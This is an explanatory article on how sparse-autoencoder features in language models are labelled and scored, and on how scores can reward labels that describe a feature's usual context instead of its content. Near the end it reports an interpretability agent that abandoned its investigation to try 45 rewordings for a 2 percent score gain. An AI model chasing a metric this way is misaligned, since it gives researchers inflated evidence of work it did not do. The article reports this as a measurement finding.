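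$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\!\left(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(i)}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\!\left(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(j)}\right)}$$

Here **z**ₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list of reserved activations at one token in example *i*, **z**ₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list at the token before it, *s* measures how similar two lists are, and *N* is the number of examples in a training batch. The term is small when each token resembles its own predecessor more than it resembles those in the other examples. The full objective also includes the same term with the roles of the earlier and later tokens swapped.

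The reserved features carried more information about subject matter. Bhalla and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their activations for exam questions, and these identified the subject better than classifiers trained on an ordinary autoencoder's activations. In a small model, replacing the new term with a simpler reward for similarity between neighbouring tokens lowered accuracy by 0.07 for identifying the subject and by 0.10 for identifying which question a token came from. Steering with the reserved features also changed the topic of the model's text without making it repeat single words. However, the new autoencoder scored no better than ordinary ones on an automated test of the labels.

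A feature that changes slowly does not necessarily represent a behaviour. Rechecking can begin and end within a sentence, so rewarding features for staying active may favour those for the topic of a solution over those for the moment when the model identifies a mistake. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) raises a similar objection, that features for concepts are often active at scattered points in a text. The reward could also produce features for the situation in which a behaviour usually occurs, where ordinary training produces features for the phrase that usually accompanies it.

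In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show that the ordinary objective implicitly assumes that the features at one token are independent of those at every other. Yet up to 100 preceding tokens could account for as much as 80 percent of the variation in the model's activity at a token. Their method instead splits that activity into the part it can predict from earlier tokens and a remainder, and uses a sparse code only for the remainder.

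Grouping the tokens of a story by their ordinary sparse codes mostly put tokens of the same word together, such as each "and" with the other "and"s, while grouping them by the predicted part put tokens from the same event together. The two also differed on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb although "the old man" looks like a noun phrase. The ordinary codes matched the misleading reading, and the predicted part matched the correct one. This doesn't mean that the model had identified "man" as a verb when it reached that word, because the words that show this come later.

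The result fits the theorem, because Lubana and colleagues apply the sparsity penalty only to the remainder. The predicted part has no such penalty, so it can keep information that is spread over many directions. But that part is no longer a short list of active features, so it is harder to label one feature at a time. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the features sparse and learns a separate timescale for each one, which might suit both a topic that lasts for pages and a correction that lasts for a few words.

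In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether attention to order makes features less dependent on cues. They removed the usual cue words from text and looked for backtracking, where a writer abandons one approach and tries another. An ordinary autoencoder and a temporal one each found fewer than 5 percent of the cases, while one trained on averages over whole stretches of text found 66 percent. These figures do not include false alarms, which matter just as much because a backtracking feature should ignore "Please wait by the entrance".

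## How labelling programs write a description

Even if a dictionary contains a true feature for rechecking, that feature may be labelled "the word 'wait'", because a separate program usually writes the label. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and asked it for a short explanation. Most labelling programs still use their method. They collect activations, choose exemplars, mark the active tokens, and put the result in a prompt for a language model, which returns a phrase or sentence.

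Labelling has become much cheaper since then. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, estimated in 2024 that its program could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. But every step can bias the label towards the wording or the situation.

### From activations to a sentence

The program first needs text to run through the model. Paulo and colleagues, who wrote Delphi, ran ten million tokens through Gemma 2 9B in pieces of 256 tokens, and about 15 percent of the features in the larger dictionary never activated. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, 5 percent never activated. Some features probably need more preceding text than a short piece contains, so short pieces favour features that respond to wording. Changing the corpus had a larger effect than lengthening the pieces, since only 1 percent of the features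 never activated on text closer to the autoencoder's training data, even with short pieces.

The program then chooses exemplars and shortens them. Delphi's are 32 tokens long, which is enough to show a phrase but often too short to show the situation in which it was used. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that such short excerpts make complex features harder to identify. They also found that labels based on the strongest exemplars tend to be concise and specific but don't fit the weaker activations, while labels based on a sample from the whole range can be too broad to be useful.

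Current programs differ in which examples they use to write a description. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical program as sampling examples from the whole range of activation strengths. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, uses the strongest examples but treats the resulting labels as brief aids to the reader, not definitive names.

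An exemplar can also include text that comes after the active token. If a feature is active on "time" in "Once upon a time there was a miller", the word "miller" cannot have contributed to the activation, because the model had not reached it yet. If every exemplar contains millers and princesses, the labeller may still name the feature after them. Later text therefore makes a label describing the situation more likely, although it can also show what the model was about to predict.

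Next, the program marks the active tokens. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares two formats that Neuronpedia uses. The older one, based on the work of Bills and colleagues, lists the tokens of the five strongest exemplars one per line, each with its activation rescaled from 0 to 10. A fairy-tale opening might become "Once 2", "upon 5", "a 3" and "time 10". The newer format, based on Delphi, shows 20 exemplars as ordinary text with marks around the active tokens. Compared with ordinary text, the list probably draws more attention to individual words and makes the passage harder to follow.

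The two formats also come with different instructions. With the list, the labelling model has to complete the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find", which assumes that the neuron finds one main thing. With the marked text, it has to describe what the examples have in common, which can include the text that usually surrounds the active tokens as well as the tokens themselves.

Finally, the model writes its answer, which is typically 10 to 20 tokens long according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. An answer this short may have room for only a phrase or the situation in which it appears, even if the model has identified both.

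### Two opposite instructions

A prompt can also specify whether a label should describe wording or situation. Meng and colleagues needed good labels to train their verbaliser, a language model that describes features without seeing exemplars. They had another language model grade labels from Neuronpedia and kept those with high grades. The grading prompt includes the instruction "Do not reward explanations that describe only the whole sentence topic". Wang and colleagues, who train autoencoders on whole passages, ask their labelling model for a shared topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function and tell it, "Do not search for a trigger token".

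Suppose both groups had the same twenty fairy-tale openings. Regardless of what the feature responds to, the first prompt would count against the label "children's stories" and could allow "the phrase 'once upon a time'", while the second would encourage "children's stories" and discourage any mention of the phrase.

Each instruction nevertheless suits the features it was written for. If an ordinary feature is active on only four tokens of a 128-token fairy tale, the label "children's stories" doesn't show which four. Meng and colleagues therefore direct the grader to the most active token and the part it plays in the surrounding text. A label that mentions the situation could still get a high grade if it describes something the marked words do, as "phrases that open a story" does.

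Wang and colleagues' autoencoders average the model's activity over a passage and then encode the average, so each feature has one activation for the whole passage rather than one per token. In a passage of 128 tokens, each token contributes 1/128 of the average, so a single word usually has much less influence than a subject that affects most of the tokens.

But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging preserves surface details as well as meaning, so a feature could respond to a repeated phrase or a standard legal notice. When they examined 1,000 random features from the autoencoder that reconstructs these averages, 34.8 percent represented a stable concept that no surface pattern could explain. Some of the others may have had no pattern at all, but for any that tracked a fixed phrase, the labelling prompt discouraged the correct description.

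Wang and colleagues also used this prompt for the ordinary autoencoders in their comparison, though features in those autoencoders can have trigger tokens. A feature for "wait" would then get a label about the topic or purpose of the passages, and that label might predict its activations badly. The prompt may therefore account for part of the ordinary autoencoders' lower interpretability score.

### Fifty labels checked by hand

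Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Each label had to cover most of the feature's activations, hold up on edge cases, have clear boundaries, mention any clear effect on the output, and be short enough to read easily. Nineteen of the 50 labels failed at least one requirement.

| Problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
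| Described the input to a feature that is mainly about the output | 7 | A description of the preceding text for a feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | An 89-word list of weekdays and time ranges |

The standard was strict, since an accurate label could still fail for being hard to read, and the first 50 features are not a random sample. Even so, the seven output features point to a weakness in the method. A program that shows only passages gives the labelling model no direct evidence of how a feature affects the output.

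Shortening a label can also change its meaning. Parkhamchuk and Payne replaced the 89-word list with "temporal information in formal event announcements", which is much easier to read but describes the tokens' setting rather than the tokens themselves. If the feature is just as active when two friends arrange to meet on Tuesday from seven to nine, the shorter label is a situation-reading mistake.

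Meng and colleagues found a higher failure rate when they checked 200 random features from a middle layer of Gemma 3 27B. The exemplars had no coherent pattern for 155 features. Of the remaining 45, Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. The two reviews used different models, labels and standards, so their rates are not directly comparable. But the second review suggests that for many features the exemplars don't support any short label, and readers can't tell this from the output of a program that always returns one.

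### Describing a feature by its effect

Paulo and colleagues describe an output feature in Gemma 2 9B. Activating it makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two ways to label such features from their effects.

The first, VocabProj, asks which tokens a feature's direction would promote if the model used it directly to make a prediction:

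$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$$

Here **d** is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its final prediction, and *W*ᵤ is the matrix that converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest entries in **w** belong to the tokens the direction promotes most, and the lowest to those it suppresses most. A language model reads the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a label. This method takes one matrix multiplication and no exemplars, but it doesn't account for what later layers do with the feature, and it works less well for early layers.

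The second, TokenChange, steers the model. It runs the model on 32 random excerpts, repeats the run with the feature held at a high value, and averages the change in each token's score. The labelling model then receives the tokens whose scores changed most. These changes include the contribution of the later layers, which process the altered activity.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with exemplar-based ones in two tests. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of text, one written while the researchers steered the feature and two written while they steered other features. The label passed if the judge matched it to the right set, which would happen a third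 of the time by guessing.

Exemplar-based labels did better on the input test and output-based labels did better on the output test, in some cases by 15 to 30 percent. Labels that combined exemplars with both kinds of output evidence usually did best on both tests. For Gemma 2, the combinations improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 percent.

However, the input test is too lenient to show whether a feature responds to a phrase or to the situation in which the phrase usually appears. A model given the label "fairy tales" would probably write some sentences containing "once upon a time", and so would a model given the phrase itself as the label. Both labels would then pass, whichever one was right.

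Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared exemplar-based and VocabProj labels by hand for 100 features. The two labels were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent, they described different aspects that made more sense together, as with the feature for war as a figure of speech. For another feature in this group, the exemplars suggested political events and milestones, while the promoted tokens concerned days, weeks and months. For another 23 percent, the VocabProj label was a more general version of the exemplar-based label, and for 13 percent the two had no clear relation. The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so agreement may be lower among labels in general.

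Promoted tokens can help identify wording, as "upon" did for the GPT-2 feature in the first section. But the same tokens often appear together in text about different things, so a feature that promotes "nurse", "ward" and "doctor" might represent hospitals, illness or television medical dramas. The methods also cannot easily describe a feature that has no natural expression in words, such as one for a token's position in the text.

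Output evidence can help find text that activates features that seemed inactive. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never activated on Neuronpedia's sample and built prompts from the tokens and descriptions that the two methods produced. They activated 62 percent of the features from the residual stream, the activity that passes from layer to layer, but only 9 percent of those from another part of the model. In 73 percent of the successful cases, a start-of-text marker followed by one token was enough. Those features could activate on a token without surrounding context, although text that short is unusual input for a language model.

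### Labels in parts

When a label is a single sentence, it is easy to mix a feature's content with its usual company. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automated labels are often too broad and don't account for features with several unrelated meanings. They propose labels made of separate components, which a program improves through a branching series of revisions. The program can also test these labels on hard negatives. In principle, separate components let it correct one part of a label without rewriting the rest.

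Boggust and colleagues describe features in a small formal language instead of ordinary sentences. Its main elements separate several things that a normal label may not distinguish.

| Element | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Words from one area of meaning | "red", "blue" |
| Context | One of the above, but only in a certain setting | A colour in politics, as in "Green Party" but not "green apple" |

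In a structured label, a field resembles what linguists call semantic preference, and a context adds the situation. A label that combines them can specify that a feature needs a certain word in a certain setting. On features from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, structured labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones and more consistent. When the program labelled the same feature repeatedly from different sets of examples, the structured labels were identical 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 percent and zero for the two ordinary methods.

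Descriptions can be consistent and still be wrong. If a labelling model is given only fairy-tale openings, there is no way to tell from those examples whether the description should add the context "children's stories". But a reader can at least see whether the description includes it.

To test whether structured labels help readers, Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 features and asked them to write, for each feature, three phrases that would activate it and one near miss that would not. On nine of the features, the experts did at least as well with structured labels as with ordinary ones. One feature responded to forms of "expected to", and its ordinary label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. One participant offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss because nobody in the sentence anticipates anything,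 but the feature was highly active on it. The label's remark about anticipation described how the phrase is usually used, and the participant mistook it for a condition for activating the feature.

Structured labels can also mislead. The field "musician" described a feature for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but a reader could reasonably expect the feature to activate on "guitarist".

### Agents that test their labels

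A program can also test possible labels before it writes the final description. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a group of language models starts with a feature's ten strongest exemplars and proposes four labels. For each label, it writes a text that should activate the feature and measures the activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the label, or keeps it and tries another text. If several labels remain, the final description can include more than one.

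Some of the results differ from Neuronpedia's labels in ways that matter for wording and situation.

| Neuronpedia's label | SAGE's label |
|---|---|
| Land-based contexts such as habitats, ecosystems, animals or planets | The word "terrestrial" and fragments of it |
| Java exceptions in code and logs, especially invalid arguments | The string "IllegalArgument" |
| Negative contractions with "n't" | The contraction "can't" |
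| Thread synchronisation in software, especially locks | Locks in program code, but not in ordinary English |

If SAGE is right, the first label mistook the feature's usual setting for its content, and the second came close to doing so. The lock feature is different because its setting in program code does matter, as it stayed inactive on "He turned the lock on the door". Neuronpedia's label already described that setting but did not exclude ordinary locks.

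Han and colleagues tested 120 features from three models. Averaged over the 12 layers they used, the score for writing new text that activates the feature rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.59 with SAGE's. The score for predicting activations on other text rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. SAGE has an advantage on the first measure because it keeps labels whose test texts activate the feature. A feature can also activate on every text written for a label that is too narrow, so it is just as important to test texts that should not activate the feature if the label is right.

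Such testing is expensive. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which could also steer the model, cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, roughly 450 to 2,000 times EleutherAI's 2024 estimate for Delphi with an open model. The agent sometimes lost early findings during a long investigation, or replaced a correct label with a worse one. Letting it save notes helped, but the agent did no better than Delphi on the usual automated scores.

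*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses a similar process, in which an agent generates, refines and ranks hypotheses by running Python code. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) reverses the task. The agent receives a description of a concept and must find the matching feature by writing up to 64 texts per request and seeing which features respond. Researchers then test its choice with separate texts and steering. The agent's own texts can mislead it. If it looks for a bereavement feature by writing only condolence cards, it may instead find a feature for the phrase "sorry for your loss".

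### Turning activity directly into text

Meng and colleagues' verbaliser receives a feature's direction and a fixed prompt ending "The target concept is:", then completes the sentence. For new features, their best version agreed with Neuronpedia's label 52 to 81 percent of the time, depending on how they chose the features. The same model without training on Neuronpedia's labels agreed at most 2.5 percent of the time.

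Agreement is a loose standard here because the judge also accepted concepts with a strong contextual association. "Bereavement" could count as agreeing with "the phrase 'sorry for your loss'", so the score would not show whether the verbaliser had described the content or what usually accompanies it.

In some cases, the verbaliser's label was closer than Neuronpedia's to the wording of the exemplars. Neuronpedia labelled one feature as lasting, enduring and eternal states, while the verbaliser wrote "forever", which was the most active token in every exemplar. Neuronpedia labelled another as energetic social activities and atmospheres. The verbaliser wrote "lively atmosphere", and the most active token was always "lively", whether the text was about a debate, music or a place. A direction may contain information that exemplars obscure. The verbaliser may also have learned to describe the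 marked token from its training labels, since the grader had favoured labels that did so.

A verbaliser also produces a label when there is no feature to describe. Meng and colleagues reversed some directions before inserting them. Standard autoencoder features cannot have negative activations, so a reversed direction does not represent any such feature being active. The verbaliser still produced "lesson plan" for the reverse of "lessons learned", and "dates and years" for the reverse of "recent events and time". Meng and colleagues think the verbaliser has learned how meaning changes with a direction's sign. Even if they are right, someone who saw only "lesson plan" could not tell that the label did not describe a normal feature.

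Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, describe the model's activity at a token instead of a single feature. One language model writes a description, and a second tries to reconstruct the original activity from it. This does not require existing labels. However, a description can help with reconstruction without being entirely true. Suppose the activity comes from the opening of a bedtime story. A description that mentions a princess might help the second model reconstruct it even if the story has no princess, because princesses are common in such stories. When the first model invents context, it is likely to add details that usually accompany the real content, so the error is hard to notice without the original text.

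### A label with separate fields

A more informative label could record the wording, situation, tone and effect separately, with evidence for each. The table shows such a label for an imaginary feature whose examples are all rejection letters. The activations and steering results are invented.

| Field | Description | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Regret to inform" in any tense. "Regret" alone is not enough. | 7.4 on the full phrase and 0.5 on "I regret the haircut" |
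| Situation | Usually a rejection letter, but the feature does not require one. | 6.9 on the phrase in a grammar exercise and 0.3 on a rejection that begins "We have chosen another candidate" |
| Tone | Usually bad news, but the feature does not require it. | 7.0 on the phrase in a party invitation that is obviously joking from the first line |
| Effect | Makes the model more likely to refuse politely. | Steering raises the probability of "unfortunately" and "unable" in answers to ordinary questions |

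A program that returned only one phrase might call this feature "rejection letters". That label would be a fair description of the feature's effect, but it would wrongly predict that the feature activates on the letter that begins "We have chosen another candidate".

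## How descriptions are scored, and what the scores reward

Researchers normally score a label by giving it to a judge, usually a language model, and asking it to predict where the feature is active. The score therefore depends on the test passages as well as the label. For example, the label "rejection letters" fails on a rejection with unusual wording, but a tester would learn this only by including such a letter. In the most common tests, a label that describes a feature's usual company can score nearly as well as one that describes its content.

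### Predicting activations from a label

The oldest of these tests is simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced together with their labelling method. The judge reads the label and predicts the activation at every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random guesses.

In detection, the judge only decides whether each passage as a whole activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues test a label on 100 non-activating passages and 100 activating ones, ranking the activating passages by strength and taking ten from each tenth of the ranking. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Embedding scoring needs no judge. A small model turns the label and the passages into lists of numbers, and the score measures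 whether the label's list is closer to those of the activating passages than to those of the non-activating ones.

The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates of what each test costs with an open model and how well its scores match human ratings of 81 labels. It also includes surprisal, which measures whether a language model predicts the activating passages better when given the label.

| Test | What it checks | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
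|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicted activation at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the right ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Whether the label resembles the activating passages | $50 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | Whether the label makes the passages less surprising | not given | 0.34 |

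The human raters judged how well a label described the marked tokens in a passage. They had no reason to consider what else the label would cover, so a label that was too broad could still get a high rating. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that a test can detect overly broad labels.

Researchers often report detection scores as balanced accuracy. In EleutherAI's 2024 version of the test, each feature had 50 activating passages and 20 non-activating ones, so a judge who always answered "active" would be right 71 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the judge's success on the two groups:

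$$\text{Balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

*TP* is the number of activating passages that the judge identifies, and *FN* is the number it misses. *TN* is the number of non-activating passages that it rejects, and *FP* is the number it wrongly accepts. A judge that always answers "active" gets 1 on the first fraction, which is the recall, and 0 on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Other researchers use the AUROC, which is the chance that the judge considers a random activating passage more likely to be active than a random non-activating one. Guessing also gives an AUROC of 0.5.

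The score of a single feature can also vary a lot by chance. van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly on two models, changing one choice at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features, so 1 means perfect consistency. When they only reworded the labels, the reliability of detection was 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on the other, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. When they drew a new random set of activating passages, the reliability of detection fell to 0.18 and 0.07. The ten features that scored best on one draw were no more likely than chance to be among the ten best on the next. Average scores changed much less, so comparing large groups of labels is safer than trusting any single score.

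### A wrong label with a good score

Suppose a feature responds only to the verb "cause", and a program labels it "unpleasant events". The figures here are invented, though the first is based on Stubbs's count of how often the verb appears with negative words. Of the passages that activate the feature, 80 percent describe something unpleasant, so a judge who relies on the label identifies 80 percent of them correctly. Of random passages that do not activate it, 10 percent describe something unpleasant, so the judge correctly rejects the other 90 percent. The balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85.

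Suppose the tester replaces the random passages with hard negatives such as "The flood ruined the harvest", which describe unpleasant events without using the verb. If 90 percent of them fit the label, the judge correctly rejects only 10 percent, and the score is (0.80 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.45. The label "forms of the verb 'cause'" scores 1.0 in both tests.

| Label | Activating passages that fit | Non-activating passages that fit | Balanced accuracy |
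|---|---|---|---|
| "Unpleasant events", random passages | 80% | 10% | 0.85 |
| "Unpleasant events", hard negatives | 80% | 90% | 0.45 |
| "Forms of the verb 'cause'", random passages | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| "Forms of the verb 'cause'", hard negatives | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |

A researcher who saw only the score of 0.85 would probably accept the wrong label. But 0.45 is not a fair measure of the label's accuracy on ordinary text either. The label does help predict where the feature is active in such text, and a tester can make almost any imperfect label fail by choosing enough non-activating passages that fit it. A test set of half random passages and half hard negatives would give 0.65. Scores from different tests are comparable only if the tests chose their non-activating passages in the same way.

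A label can get a perfect score even if it leaves out a condition. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the hypothetical example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears anywhere else in the data, the label "Tom" scores perfectly. In the paper's comparison of labels with exact text patterns, about half of the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

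Tests that check only whether a feature is active also ignore how active it is. A feature might respond strongly to "cause" with a harmful outcome and moderately to "cause" with a neutral one. A label that reversed these strengths would make the same yes-or-no predictions as the correct label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested this on 80 synthetic features with known correct labels, pairing each correct label with a reversed one. Detection and fuzzing-style scores ranked the correct label first for at most 22 of the 80 features. A score that compared strengths in coarse steps did so for 67, and the paper's own method did so for all 80.

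### Choosing harder passages

EleutherAI recognised in 2024 that random non-activating passages are a weak test of whether a label is too broad. It tried using passages that activated features with directions similar to the tested feature's as counterexamples. But similar features are often active on the same text, and its method did not fully account for this, so it put the results in an appendix.

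Ma and colleagues, who proposed labels with separate components, look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. For the "cause" feature, they might compare "Smoking causes cancer" with "Smokers often develop cancer", which fits the wrong label and would count against it. With these closer comparisons, they found biases in existing labelling methods. However, if the similarity measure compares mainly subject matter, the search will rarely turn up the same verb in a very different situation, such as "The magnet causes a current to flow".

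*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* directly compares easy and hard passages on eight models. For each model, one language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features, and another judged them. The judge saw up to 50 activating passages, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 inactive ones on which a feature with a similar direction was active. The two language models then swapped roles. The table gives the AUROC for four of the models and the average of all eight.

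| Model studied | Qwen labels, random passages | Qwen labels, hard negatives | Mistral labels, random passages | Mistral labels, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Average of eight | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Scores fell for every model in both arrangements. The labels lost roughly a third of their advantage over guessing, and the Qwen labels' small lead disappeared.

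The choice of passages can also change which training method looks better. The same work tests autoencoders trained after removing one dominant direction from the model's activity. For the most important features of Qwen 2.5 7B, with Mistral writing the labels, removing that direction raised the score on random passages from 0.59 to 0.70. On hard negatives, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.62. A researcher who used only random passages would have concluded that the new features were easier to describe.

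These results show that many labels are too broad, but not which mistake made them so. Two features with similar directions might share a topic, a word or a grammatical pattern. To test whether a label confuses wording with situation, a tester has to choose passages that contain one without the other.

### Testing a label in four ways

Another approach is to write new passages based on the label and check whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI tried this with 300 labels for GPT-2 features, and a significant fraction of the labels produced no sentence that activated the feature. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines a test of this kind with three others and uses the differences between the scores to identify what is wrong with a label.

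Their first score, clarity, compares activations on passages that a language model wrote to fit the label with activations on random natural text. Let *a*₁ be the activation on a random passage that fits the label and *a*₀ the activation on a random passage from the other group. The score is

$$G=\left|\,2\,P(a_1>a_0)-1\,\right|$$

The score is 1 if every passage that fits the description activates the feature more strongly than every passage that doesn't. It is 0 if a passage that fits is equally likely to activate the feature more strongly or less strongly than one that doesn't.

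Responsiveness uses the same formula, but only on natural passages. The tester takes passages at different activation levels, and a language model rates each one as clearly expressing the label's concept, partly expressing it or not expressing it. The tester sensibly discards the partial cases, which are the hardest to rate. When Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o, their ratings matched on 93 percent of the passages that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79 percent of those it rated as clearly expressing it, but on only 45 percent of the partial cases.

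Purity measures whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept, using the same rated passages. The tester goes down the list from the strongest activation and, at each passage with the concept, records the share of passages so far that have it. Purity is the average of those shares. For example, if only the first and third of four passages have the concept, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the purity is 0.83.

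The last score, faithfulness, measures the effect of steering. Let *R*₀ be the share of the model's outputs that express the concept when the feature is off, and *R* the highest share that any steering strength produces. Then

$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

If steering raised the share from 10 to 55 percent, the faithfulness would be 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. A related test from Paulo and colleagues, intervention scoring, checks whether text from the steered model makes the label easier to guess. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high ones, so a label that predicts activation poorly may still describe the feature's effect well.

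Puri and colleagues examined a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having ten years' experience under one's belt, but was labelled "belt". Responsiveness and purity were both high, probably because the rated passages that mentioned belts mostly used the idiom. Clarity, the only one of the three scores based on newly written text, was low because a model asked to write about belts writes about trousers and buckles, which have little to do with the feature.

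Puri and colleagues also examined published labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model trained to produce labels with high simulation scores. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity. The top 10 percent by simulation score were worse than the rest on purity and only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness. The training had apparently improved simulation scores but little else.

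### Experts and programs on 27 features

Parkhamchuk and Payne asked interpretability researchers to label features of Gemma 2 2B using Neuronpedia's tools, including steering and tests on sentences the researchers wrote themselves. They compared the researchers' labels for 27 features with labels from Delphi and from their own agent. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the automated labels and to judge all three sets.

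| Score | Experts' labels | Agent's labels | Delphi's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts scored lower because they were careful. A feature's strongest activations often looked clean, but the weaker ones, which made up over 98 percent of the total, looked different and much noisier. The experts added qualifications to cover the weaker activations, and the judge then had trouble applying the longer labels.

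Parkhamchuk and Payne's clearest example is a feature that Delphi labelled "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5 percent on detection. The expert's label, which added that the feature is also active on "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", scored 59 percent. Since the expert's label includes everything in Delphi's, a judge who applied either label exactly would accept the same "so far" passages. The additions could cause errors only on passages that contain "thus far" or "to date", and those phrases are rare in random text. If the judge saw the same kind of passages for both labels, most of the 38-point gap must have come from how the judge used the longer label. Parkhamchuk and Payne are probably right about this feature.

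Their other examples are less convincing. One expert described a feature as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. This label scored 30.5 percent on detection, much worse than guessing. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the label was accurate in manual tests, but if a capable reader applies it backwards, it is not a clear description. Another expert described a feature as anticipating words related to applications. That label scored 55 percent, while Delphi's description of the preceding text scored 85.5. Detection tests how well a description predicts where a feature is active, so correctly describing the feature's effect on the output does little to raise the score.

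The rival explanation is that many of the experts' labels were simply worse. Delphi's usual test takes equal numbers of passages from each tenth of a feature's activations, so a label that accurately covered the weaker ones should have scored higher. Human authorship alone doesn't lower scores, since Paulo and colleagues found that a person's labels scored about as well as those of language models. Van der Ben and colleagues found that rewording labels also had little effect on detection, although their rewordings kept the same content and added no conditions.

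The embedding scores are nearly equal, which suggests that the experts usually identified the right subject. They don't show that the experts' conditions were correct, because words such as "only" and "except" have little effect on a comparison of overall meaning. The comparison as a whole shows that the judge can misuse a careful label, but not how often it did. A better test would be to give human readers the same passages and all three sets of labels. For a pattern as exact as "so far", a text search could replace the judge.

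There is stronger evidence that the scores reward a particular style. The agent could see its scores while it worked. In one run it tested four theories about a feature, then stopped investigating and tried 45 rewordings in pursuit of a 2 percent gain. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted the agent's instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result did better than both Delphi and the agent.

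The scores were also higher for features tied to a single word. For the five features where one token accounted for at least half of the total activation, the best label for each scored 91.6 percent on average, compared with 76.7 percent for the five where no token accounted for as much as a tenth. A researcher who keeps only features with high-scoring labels will therefore tend to keep features for fixed wording, and may discard those for situations that people describe in many ways.

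### One label for many features

A label can be accurate and still fail to identify its feature. McCann calls this descriptive collision. The 722 hand-labelled features in that study had only 235 different labels between them, and 82.1 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. To measure how much a label reveals, McCann used the mutual information between features and labels:

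$$I=\log_2 N-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Here *N* is the number of features and *n*ₐ is the number that share label *a*. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes 9.50 bits of information, and the labels provide 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features.

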